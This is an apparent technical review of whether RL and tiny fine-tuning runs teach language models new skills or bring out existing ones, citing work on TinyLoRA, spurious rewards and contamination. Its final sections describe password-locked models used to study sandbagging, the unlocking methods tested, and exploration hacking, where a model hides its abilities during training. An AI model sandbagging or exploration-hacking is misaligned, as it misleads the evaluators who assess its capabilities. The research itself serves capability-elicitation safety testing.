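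AlphaZero's weights plausibly contain structure of the rule 54 kind. They hold the results of a very long calculation in a form the network can use in a fraction of a second. The theory doesn't prove that chess contains much such structure. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which they call a very modest amount. The case for larger amounts rests on experiments. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) describes a related theory, V-information, which starts from the premise that a learner may be unable to use information it has received. For example, readers who receive an encrypted textbook without the key have all its bits but can't use any of them.

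Something similar can happen when a language model learns from rewards. Suppose a model works on a number puzzle for 5,000 tokens, finds a shortcut by chance and gets the right answer. The reward supplies at most one bit on average, but the update makes the whole shortcut more likely to appear next time. The shortcut might take several hundred bits to write down, and the model computed those bits itself. This is consistent with the one-bit proof in *LoRA Without Regret*, which limits how much information an update carries about the reward function, not how much the update changes the model.

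*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why reinforcement learning often works better than training directly on the same data, even though a model can't create information by sampling from itself. Of the explanations it considers, the best supported is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple checker is easy to learn from data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that would do well under some simple checker.

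### Millidge's signal-to-noise account

Beren Millidge's July 2026 post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives a different reason why so few bits have such a large effect: all reward bits concern the task, but most pretraining bits don't. Millidge describes pretraining as providing a weak signal about the task amid a lot of noise.

Millidge pictures the training loss as a landscape of valleys with smaller valleys inside them. During pretraining, noise from all the unrelated predictions keeps the weights from settling into the smaller valleys. When developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, the noise falls and the loss drops quickly. On this account, reinforcement learning also reduces the noise, but only for one kind of task, so the model improves rapidly at that task and hardly at all at others.

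Millidge thinks the shortage of bits is real. In this view, reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from scratch, but it works on language models because pretraining has already brought them within a few bits of the desired behavior. Millidge gives this as the reason developers increasingly add a stage of "mid-training" on material that resembles the target task. Mid-training makes successes common enough to reward and leaves fewer bits for reinforcement learning to supply.

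The post doesn't say how to measure that distance, but the surprisal of a success is a natural candidate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is about 10 bits away from always succeeding. By this measure, the distance has to be short for each stage of training, not for the whole run. Suppose a model has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of solving a hard problem, which is a distance of 66 bits. If training on easier problems raises that chance tenfold at each of 20 stages, the model learns to solve the hard problem without covering more than about 3.3 bits in any stage. Self-play works somewhat like this because the opponent improves along with the player. A set of math or programming problems is much less certain to contain the right intermediate steps.

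Much of the account is conjecture. The post reports no measurements of gradient noise, and the nested valleys are an analogy. Good evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs a capable base model, but this has a simpler explanation than the post's: a model that never succeeds gets no useful rewards. Treating a reward as pure signal is also too generous, because the reward records only whether the answer succeeded, while the update applies it to every token, relevant or not. Millidge concedes in a footnote that the signal may vary a lot from one sample to the next.

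### Training on the model's own successes

Millidge's main evidence is the claim that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though its loss is denser. Millidge argues that the objective must explain the difference, since the answers are the same.

The objectives are closer than this suggests. A policy gradient method that gives successes a reward of 1 and failures a reward of 0, without subtracting the average, becomes supervised training on the successes. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore describes training on successes as a special case of policy gradients. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that deleting the failures from a policy gradient leaves a form of supervised fine-tuning. Training only on successes makes every token of a successful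 answer more likely, including the irrelevant ones. GRPO also makes the tokens of failed answers less likely. Irrelevant tokens tend to appear in both kinds of answer, so the two effects partly cancel. Any reduction in noise therefore comes from using the failures rather than from having fewer targets.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) compares what the methods maximize. For a problem with pass rate p, training on successes found by repeated sampling maximizes something close to log p, and GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin √p. Both increase with p, but log p gives more weight to hard problems. A small gain in pass rate at p = 0.01 counts 50 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5 under log p, and about five times as much under arcsin √p.

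Two controlled comparisons differ on how much worse training on successes is than reinforcement learning. In the first, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task where each problem has one whole-number answer. One method sampled all its answers from the base model at the start and trained on the correct ones. The other, GRPO, sampled new answers from the current model at each of 300 steps. On two sets of 100 problems, one easy and one of mixed difficulty, both methods had 19,200 sampled answers to learn from. On a curated set of 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO had 19,200 and training on successes had 14,016.

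The second comparison, from *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), drew on about 860,000 math problems. Both methods sampled new answers from the current model at every iteration. The figures below for training on successes come from the stronger of that method's two versions, which limits how far each update can move the model.

| Task and source of the successful answers | Before training | Successes only | GRPO |
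|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mixed set, sampled once | 67.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Counting, curated set, sampled once | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Counting, curated set, sampled in three rounds | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled every iteration | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Math, LLaMA-3.2-3B, sampled every iteration | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

Millidge's claim holds when the model trains on old successful answers. GRPO beat this method by 8 to 11 points in Chaudhry's comparisons, even though Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings and problem set for training on successes and did no such search for GRPO. Sampling in three rounds closed about 30% of the gap, but that 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could change on another machine. When Xiong and colleagues used new answers throughout, training on successes came within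 a point of GRPO, so a denser loss can't be a large handicap in itself.

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, models trained only on successes even improved faster at first. Their progress slowed after about 100 iterations, when their answers had become much less varied, and models trained with GRPO overtook them. Failures seem to help by keeping a model from settling too early on a few ways of answering, but they don't always help. A basic policy gradient method that used failures but didn't subtract the group's average reward scored 53.9% and 24.2% on the two models, below training on successes alone. Much of the harm came from problems on which every attempt had failed.

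Chaudhry's version of training on successes also had a weakness unrelated to the loss. It kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains on that set. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning did better than training on sampled successes, across several languages. There, the successful answers came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so poor answers from the base model can't explain the result.

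One of Chaudhry's measurements supports a different part of Millidge's account. The base model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each, so most of these problems were probably within about six bits of reach before training.

### What a small reward count can rule out

A small bit count can show that the rewards did not teach a model a large body of arbitrary content. For example, at 5.3 million bits, the rewards in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could have taught at most 98 lists like the French one. If a model knew a thousand such lists after a run of that size, it must have learned most of them elsewhere.

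Any information a new skill requires beyond the reward bits could come from pretraining or from another part of the same run. The counting argument holds the prompts fixed, so it doesn't count the information in them, and 10,000 prompts can contain millions of bits. Files and web pages that the model reads during an episode can supply more.

The count is much less informative about skills that follow from rules. Suppose that after 5,000 bits of reward a model can recite the measured properties of 10,000 chemical samples that it could not recite before. Unless it read the values during training, it must have stored most of them already. Now suppose that the model instead learns to find security flaws in programs after the same 5,000 bits. A flaw follows from the program's code and the rules of the programming language, both of which the model can see. The reward count would be the same whether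 the model already knew how to find such flaws or worked out a new method over thousands of attempts.

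## Training with few parameters, one example or uninformative rewards

Counting rewards misses any information a model picks up from its prompts and from files it reads during training. Limiting the number of trained weights caps the information from every source. Suppose a developer freezes all but P of a model's parameters and stores each of those P in b bits. They can take only 2^(P×b) combinations of values, so training can add at most P × b bits to the model, whatever the training data contained. If a very small P is enough to raise a score, any large body of facts behind the new score must already be in the frozen weights.

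### How rank sets the parameter count

Most of a language model's weights form large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the *rank*. Training adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights, rank 16 adjusts 131,072 and rank 1 adjusts 8,192. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the base model.

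A rank-1 adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters over all the matrices. Thinking Machines trained the base version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, and tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full training. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, within the noise in the results. The team chose Llama because Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen models on data that improves their math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In further runs on harder problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, the model improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full training, including on AIME competition problems kept out of training.

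Supervised fine-tuning needed more trainable parameters. Low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

However, three million parameters set only a loose limit on how much training can teach. At 16 bits each, they can hold 48 million bits, enough for about 885 lists like the arbitrary French one. Even at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, they could hold about 110. The rank-1 result shows that reinforcement learning on math needs few trained parameters, but those parameters could still store a lot of newly taught information.

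Small ranks may also do well for reasons other than capacity, perhaps partly because they keep the model close to where it started. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that raising the rank past a threshold made some GRPO runs collapse and never recover. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained model's KL divergence from the original grew with the rank in short runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

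### From millions of parameters to thirteen

Ordinary LoRA can't go much lower, since even rank 1 needs d + k numbers for every matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this with a method they call TinyLoRA. It first uses a standard decomposition to find the strongest components of each frozen matrix, written U, Σ and V. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains only a small square matrix R that recombines them:

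W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

TinyLoRA builds R out of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and trains only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many of the model's weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the model can be trained with as few as one parameter. Changing a shared number adjusts all of those weight matrices at once, in a way fixed before training.

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Training a single parameter added about 4 points of accuracy. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, so they hold at most 208 bits. This limit is far tighter than the one from counting rewards, since the run scored about 90,000 answers. 208 bits are enough to record the translations of about 17 French words chosen in advance.

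The 15-point gain on GSM8K is probably less impressive than it looks, because much of it may come from handling one particular prompt and answer format better. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but for a second set of experiments it lists the same model at 88.2%, a figure taken from another team's evaluation.

In the second set, the team trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first and last rows come from the other team's evaluation.

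| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits each | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 25.7% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91.8% | 74.6% | 27.1% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 92.2% | 76.6% | 37.1% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 92.8% | 78.0% | 37.1% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 91.7% | 78.2% | 38.6% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

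On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. But on Minerva Math, training 13 parameters gave only about a tenth of the gain.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with the same number of trained parameters. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrations make the model use its few trained parameters to learn wording as well as method, while rewards depend only on success. This is similar to Millidge's signal-to-noise account.

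The small number of parameters can't fully explain why supervised fine-tuning did worse. Some setting of the 13 parameters gives 91%, and supervised fine-tuning could have reached it, but its objective led to a different one. The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the training answers, which came from outside for supervised fine-tuning and from the model itself for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

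Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, for instance toward longer answers.

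*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The share recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as more parameters were trained. This pattern held across several task types, model sizes and model families.

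At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold 1,600 bits. Their positions add nothing to this count because they were chosen at random, without regard to the task. If training had searched for the best 100 parameters out of 8 billion, their positions could have recorded nearly 2,800 more bits. The numbers are upper limits on what each task needs, since fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

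### One training problem

A developer can also restrict the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. They repeated it 128 times in every batch, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from MATH, and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average over six math benchmarks. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. The team picked the checkpoints that scored best on the test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the trained scores.

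Training on another problem worked nearly as well, at 72.8% and 35.0%, although the problem contained very little that was new to the model. The task is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The base model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048. In 128 attempts, it gave the correct root, about 12.7, 57.8% of the time, and the answer key's 12.8 only 6.3% of the time. Learning which answer the checker accepts therefore takes about 4 bits. The model made more than a million attempts, but their rewards together could reveal no more than these 4 bits about the answer key.

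Scores rose in all seven subject areas of MATH-500. Four bits about a wind speed don't contain a method for geometry or number theory, so the improvement must have come from the base model and whatever it worked out during its own attempts.

Much of what the training changed was basic, such as formatting answers and avoiding repetition. Before training, the model put a final answer in the required box on only 60% of the MATH-500 problems, and about 40% of its answers ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the sail problem and rewarded every answer the checker could read, right or wrong, its MATH-500 score rose to 65.4%. That was about four-fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Training with no reward, only a loss term that encourages varied output, brought the score to 63.4% after 20 steps.

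A second model that graded answers whether or not they were boxed gave the base model almost the same score, 35.8%, so the base model's failures were not simply correct answers left outside the box. More likely, the base model often got stuck before reaching an answer.

Prompting achieved much of the same effect. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. The model already had most of this ability by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because one worked sail problem does not effectively provide the skill of solving the other problems in MATH-500.

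The remaining improvement is harder to explain. The model learned to answer its one training problem almost perfectly within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand. By step 1,860, its answers to that problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems were still readable and 74% of them were right. Wang and colleagues think the term that encourages variety kept causing occasional mistakes, so some groups of answers still had both passes and failures to learn from. They leave open why this helps with other problems.

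Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained little from either amount of data. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the full set of training problems but tested progressively worse rewards. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five reward rules.

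| Answers that received a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers with anything in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry zero bits about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain can't come from information in them. The model must already have been able to produce the additional correct answers. It still isn't obvious why training on random rewards helps, since their average advantage is zero and the updates to each token's probability should cancel out.

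The likely cause is *clipping*, a safety limit in GRPO. With a typical setting, if a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the answer, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm does the opposite. Under random rewards, both rules tend to bring a token back toward its starting probability. But a token that started at 0.85 can't rise by 20%, which would make its probability 1.02. Only the rule that pushes it back up can apply, so over many steps, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely.

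Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. This change in how often the model uses code is only about 0.4 bits per answer, measured as a KL divergence.

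To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues made the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which added 15.0 points without any training. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance. But code is only part of the explanation. When the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH-500 gain was as large as before, though gains on harder benchmarks shrank. The team suggests that the model also improved in other ways, such as repeating itself less.

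The same rewards mostly failed on other model families. The score of OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat unless the rewards were correct. Llama models often showed no improvement or got worse. They lacked the useful habit. Making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start its answers with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Reasoning or remembered answers

The Qwen model may have recalled some of the MATH-500 answers instead of working them out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, the rate of exact completions was 0.0% for both models. This is strong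 evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the test problems, which is known as *contamination*.

To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, until it scored above its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

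The arithmetic test doesn't fully establish this, because it differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. The habits that helped on word problems may help less with long calculations. The reward also differed, measuring how close an answer came because exact matches were too rare to learn from. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside the network and identifies layers involved in recalling them. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

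Results on new competition problems also suggest contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. They found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, as well as in Qwen2.5-Math. They calculated that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal by itself, and argue that it mainly makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. However, they tested mostly on MATH-500, and they cite work by Oertell and colleagues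 that found no consistent benefit from random rewards and sometimes harm.

Some of the reported gains may come from measuring the untrained model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards did. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability.

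Under any of these explanations, random rewards elicited something already in the model. Which explanation is right still matters a great deal to an assessor, because a better way of reasoning would also help with new problems, while remembered answers help only with problems the model has already seen.

### The same 29 demonstrations at three model sizes

If small amounts of training work by bringing out abilities a model already has, the same training should do less for a model with fewer of them. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tested this by training three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The traces gave the 32-billion-parameter model substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse at solving problems, but they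 became better at predicting traces they had not seen, so they apparently learned what such reasoning looks like.

A larger model also has more weights to train, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 LoRA, which has roughly 10 million trainable parameters. That is 0.03% as many as in full training and far fewer than either small model has in total, yet the large model still improved substantially. All three models were trained on the same traces, so nobody could have predicted which would benefit by counting the bits in the text.

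The 7-billion-parameter model may still have had latent reasoning ability, since Morris and colleagues improved a model of that family and size by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Long traces from a much stronger model may be a poor way to bring out a small model's skills because they require a style of reasoning it can't sustain.

### What the frozen network contributes

A cap on the number of trained parameters limits only what training adds, not what the model already knows. Training a single one-bit parameter might get a model that already knows French to start using it, but might do nothing for a model that knows no French.

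The frozen network may contain only some of the parts of a skill. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment may be an example. The untrained Qwen model was already good at single steps, and correct rewards improved its long calculations beyond the best of 16 attempts. Learning to carry out known steps reliably in sequence might take very few bits, so we can't tell from a small parameter count or a small reward count whether the model already had this skill or assembled it during training.

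Needing more parameters also doesn't prove that training taught the model something. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models on GSM8K, but this may reflect how well the few preset ways of adjusting the weights happen to suit each network. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture and pretraining as possible reasons.

Results on easy benchmarks may not carry over to hard ones. When Morris and colleagues trained 392 parameters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got 83% of full training's gain on GSM8K but only 50% on AIME 2024. The AIME score rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, compared with 40.0% for full training. These AIME figures are imprecise because the test has just 30 problems, and a larger update of 6,272 parameters scored only 16.7%.

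TinyLoRA's results also come only from math. A task that depends on new measurements would be a much harder test for such a small update. If each measurement took 10 bits to record, 13 parameters could store about 20 measurements.

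## Unlocking hidden skills with a few demonstrations

When training only 13 parameters of a model, or training it on a single problem, raises its score, the model probably already had the skill. The main evidence for this is that so little training was needed, which makes the argument circular. To test this inference, researchers need a model that they know has a skill ordinary prompts don't reveal. They can then measure how much training it takes to bring the skill out and tell when a method has missed it.

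Few natural examples of hidden skills are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own by locking skills behind a password. An earlier post, *Password-locked models*, had proposed the idea and claimed that evaluators could greatly underestimate such models if they used prompts, and sometimes if they used reinforcement learning, but not if they used supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

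### How to lock a model

To hide a model's math skill, Greenblatt and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter math model from DeepSeek and collected its answers to a set of problems. They then trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate those answers. Pythia learned to attempt the problems in the right form but still got nearly all of them wrong. Finally, they trained the DeepSeek model to reproduce its own answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and Pythia's answers when there was no password.

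Roger and Greenblatt report that the password for one of the math models was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The password contains no mathematics, yet the locked model solved about 45% of the problems with it and only about 3% without it. The model therefore has the skill by the earlier definition, since a prompt that doesn't supply the skill brings it out.

The team locked models on four main tasks.

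| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

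They used 40% of the problems to lock the model, 30% to try to unlock it, 20% to test it and 10% to train the weak model.

### What demonstrations unlocked

On the three tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations.

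The locked math model stayed locked with up to ten worked examples in its prompt, and two simple jailbreaks also failed. Only phrases very close to the password unlocked it. Ten examples in a prompt contain more information than one training demonstration, but a prompt doesn't change the weights that implement the lock.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama-7B, which is often wrong, the unlocked model did better than Llama-7B, probably because it couldn't copy all of Llama's mistakes. But however many demonstrations they used, the model never did as well as it did with the password. They point out that this weakens conclusions from safety tests such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which tried to bring out dangerous skills using demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

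Even correct demonstrations can fail to unlock a skill fully if they are hard for the model to imitate. Training on the reference explanations of code errors left a large gap to the score with the password, but training on the strong model's own explanations closed that gap.

Unlocking also spread well beyond the demonstrated problems. Demonstrations from one branch of math or one level of difficulty unlocked the others. In a model with locks on both code and math, training on either one unlocked both, even when each had its own password, although the separate-password locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, how far unlocking spread depended on the subject.

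In another version, the model answered problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few good Spanish answers were enough to unlock its ability to solve the Spanish problems, although the locking data contained no good answers in that form.

The weak model, Pythia-1B, provides a rough comparison with teaching. It was trained on strong answers to about 1,250 MATH problems, a tenth of the total, and still solved only a few percent. The locked DeepSeek model recovered most of its performance from eight answers, according to a co-author's talk for FAR.AI, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden skill. But it fits the finding that 29 reasoning traces helped a 32-billion-parameter model much more than smaller ones.

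### Training on rewards alone

An evaluator may be able to check answers but not write good ones. To study this case, Greenblatt and colleagues gave the locked models no demonstrations and rewarded only correct answers. They compared two main methods.

In *expert iteration*, the model answers 640 problems, the trainer keeps the 64 best answers, and the model trains on those. The trainer breaks ties at random, so if fewer than 64 answers are correct, some wrong ones are kept. The team repeated this 50 times. The other method, *iterated DPO* (direct preference optimization), samples two answers to each of about 1,100 problems and trains the model to prefer the better one whenever their scores differ. The team ran 12 rounds.

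Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. They did worse on math when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely solves a MATH problem, and their results also worsened as the imitated model became weaker.

In the most extreme case, the team trained the locked model to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution whenever the password was missing. This model never produces a working program by chance, and reinforcement learning failed to unlock it. Supervised fine-tuning still unlocked it, with only slightly more demonstrations than the other locks needed.

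The first round of expert iteration shows why occasional successes are important. If the model solves 3% of problems, 640 attempts produce about 19 correct answers. The trainer fills the other 45 places in the 64-example training set with wrong answers, so about 30% of the set is correct, ten times the original rate. If the model solves only one problem in 10,000, about 94% of such rounds produce no correct answers.

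### Comparing the bits in demonstrations and rewards

The number of bits can't explain why a few demonstrations could open the random-output lock when rewards could not. Suppose a demonstration is 200 tokens long and has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits per token under the locked model. These figures are assumed, not taken from the study. The demonstration then carries 300 bits, while fifty rounds of 640 scored answers carry at most 32,000 bits, over 100 times as many.

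The limit of 32,000 bits can be lowered. In expert iteration, the scores affect training only by determining which 64 of the 640 answers the trainer keeps. There are about 2²⁹⁶ ways to choose them, so the scores supply at most about 296 bits per round, roughly as many as the demonstration, and at most about 14,800 bits over fifty rounds. If every answer fails, the trainer chooses at random, so the scores supply no bits.

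A demonstration is more useful than a reward because it can show the model an answer it would almost never write itself. Rewards only compare answers the model already writes. While the model is locked, most of those imitate Pythia, and even a correct one may be a lucky guess rather than an example of the strong behavior.

A long demonstration also provides a lot of evidence about which behavior the trainer wants. Suppose the strong behavior would predict the same 200 tokens at 1 bit each, compared with 1.5 for the weak behavior. The demonstration then takes 100 fewer bits to encode under the strong behavior, so it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely under that behavior as under the weak one. Most of the 300 bits may concern GPT-4's choice of words, but the rest still provide overwhelming evidence that the trainer wants the strong behavior.

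A multiple-choice answer provides much less evidence. If the strong behavior gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the weak one gives it 0.35, each label provides only 0.78 bits of evidence for the strong behavior, so matching the demonstration would take about 130 labels. Gradient descent doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the estimate is close to the few hundred labels needed for MMLU.

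Greenblatt and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a full answer is more informative than a letter, and add that it is harder to memorize. A model can learn that the answer to one question is C without changing how it answers others. But reproducing a page of correct working may be easier if the model switches to its strong behavior.

### Why these locks may be easy to open

A password lock may hide the original skill only superficially. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few of the *weak* model's answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers contained almost no information about doing the tasks well, so the training must have partly disrupted the lock. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest when the team trained for four times as many passes.

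To test a deeper lock, the team trained small models from scratch on the toy task of applying a sequence of named functions to four digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and received the lock afterward. The first group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as the second. Within the second group, models locked with more data were harder to unlock. Both groups still needed few demonstrations, but the models had only 18 million parameters, so the result may not hold for hidden skills that form during large-scale pretraining.

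The locked models had also trained directly on strong answers. Roger and Greenblatt think this makes the strong behavior *salient*, or easy for further training to find. A natural hidden skill might instead require the model to combine things it knows in a way it rarely or never has before. Pythia had also learned from strong answers, so even the weak behavior resembled a serious attempt, which gave reinforcement learning an advantage.

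A model that deliberately hid its abilities could be even harder to unlock. It might avoid trying good answers during reinforcement learning, which researchers call *exploration hacking*, or show its skill only on the kinds of problems it was trained on. Roger and Greenblatt still expect demonstrations to work well on such models if the models resemble today's. They call it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on any task as narrow as MATH, though their post gives the probability as "0.8%", which must be a slip for 0.8 or 80%.

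Later work on the internals of locked models also suggests that the locks are simple. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. They compared each model's internal activations with and without the password and found the direction along which the two sets of activations differed most clearly on average. At five layers, they then set the activation's position along that direction to the value it usually has when the password is present.

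Moving the activation unlocked 94% to 101% of the hidden performance without any training. In the model examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 60% of the way, and then jumped. A direction found on grade-school science also unlocked performance on questions about hazardous biology. If a lock is essentially one switch for all the hidden skills, one demonstration could plausibly unlock them, and unlocking one subject would unlock others.

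But models can hide skills in different ways. When Le and colleagues prompted a model to answer badly, the relevant direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the trained lock, and using it on the trained lock recovered almost nothing. We therefore can't infer much about skills hidden in other ways from how easily one kind of lock opens.

### Harder locks

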